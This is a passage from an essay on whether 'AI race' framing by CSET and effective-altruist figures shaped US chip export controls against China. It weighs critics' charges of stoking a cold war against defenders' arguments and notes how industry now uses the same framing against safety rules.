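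*Careless talk on US-China AI competition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a version of this complaint and warns against language that supports a "conflict-oriented mindset." Transformer's article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, who calls it an open secret in Washington that attaching the word "China" to anything gets it done. The article argues that the story of a race may rest on a mistaken picture of China's priorities, and that it is crowding out useful policy and undermining cooperation.

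When the US-China commission questioned Toner in 2019, for example, she warned its members against treating AI as something to lock inside the country's borders. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* recounts that the commission later asked Congress to fund a program like the Manhattan Project to win a race to AGI. It would be unfair to blame Toner for advice she hadn't given, but the episode illustrates how little control an adviser has once officials see a technology as part of a contest.

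In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed export controls on sales to China of advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. CSET's research had influenced the thinking behind the controls, and Matheny had urged Congress to restrict chipmaking equipment when he was CSET's director. The writer Jacob Davis argued in the socialist magazine Jacobin that longtermists were helping to start a new cold war, and Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) repeated the charge. The forum discussion of Davis's article, *Longtermists are pushing a new cold war with China*, was largely about whether Eric Schmidt counts as a longtermist. One participant objected that this missed the point, because the movement should learn from any harm influential people do in the name of AI risk, whatever they call themselves.

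Muehlhauser thought the chip controls were arguably among the concrete steps that had reduced worst-case risks. The argument is that if Chinese developers have fewer chips, American companies have a longer lead and can spend some of it on testing without being overtaken. Restricting China's chips also need not speed up American research. But the companies may spend the whole lead going faster, and the controls give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry and to distrust offers of cooperation.

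Toner is now critical of how the policy developed. She told Wiblin that officials had never agreed on what the controls were for, partly because "China bad" was one of the few things everyone in Washington could support. Without an agreed goal, nobody can tell whether the controls are working. A flourishing Chinese chatbot industry would show that the policy is falling short if the aim is to hold back Chinese AI in general, but not if it is to keep certain chips out of Chinese weapons. Framing a measure as a matter of security can therefore win support for it without settling what it is for.

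Defenders of CSET's approach can reply that the rivalry already existed. When Toner began working on the subject, around 2017, people in AI would ask her why anyone talked about a race with China, then offer technical reasons why AI wasn't a race. She told ChinaTalk that security officials, who were preparing for a long competition with China in which AI was only a small part, regarded such arguments as irrelevant. Refusing to discuss the competition would not have stopped it, and would have left the subject to people who were less careful about the facts. CSET's work on immigration is a fair example of what a careful analyst could add by engaging with it.

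The lack of cooperation between the two governments has other causes. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that China would stop stealing American companies' trade secrets, and according to Toner the general view is that the theft resumed within months. At the governments' 2024 talks on AI in Geneva, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who specialized in the United States and knew very little about AI. Both episodes would have given American diplomats reason for skepticism even if no think tank had written about an AI race.

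This reply defends what CSET did in 2019 better than it defends the framing today. AI was then a small part of the competition with China and is now a large one. Toner told ChinaTalk that the American AI industry uses the competition to justify everything from faster permits for data centers to avoiding regulation. An analyst who only wanted the United States to stay ahead could regard that as an unfortunate side effect. Anyone who adopted the language of security to make AI safer would have more reason to regret it, because companies now use the same language to argue against safety rules.
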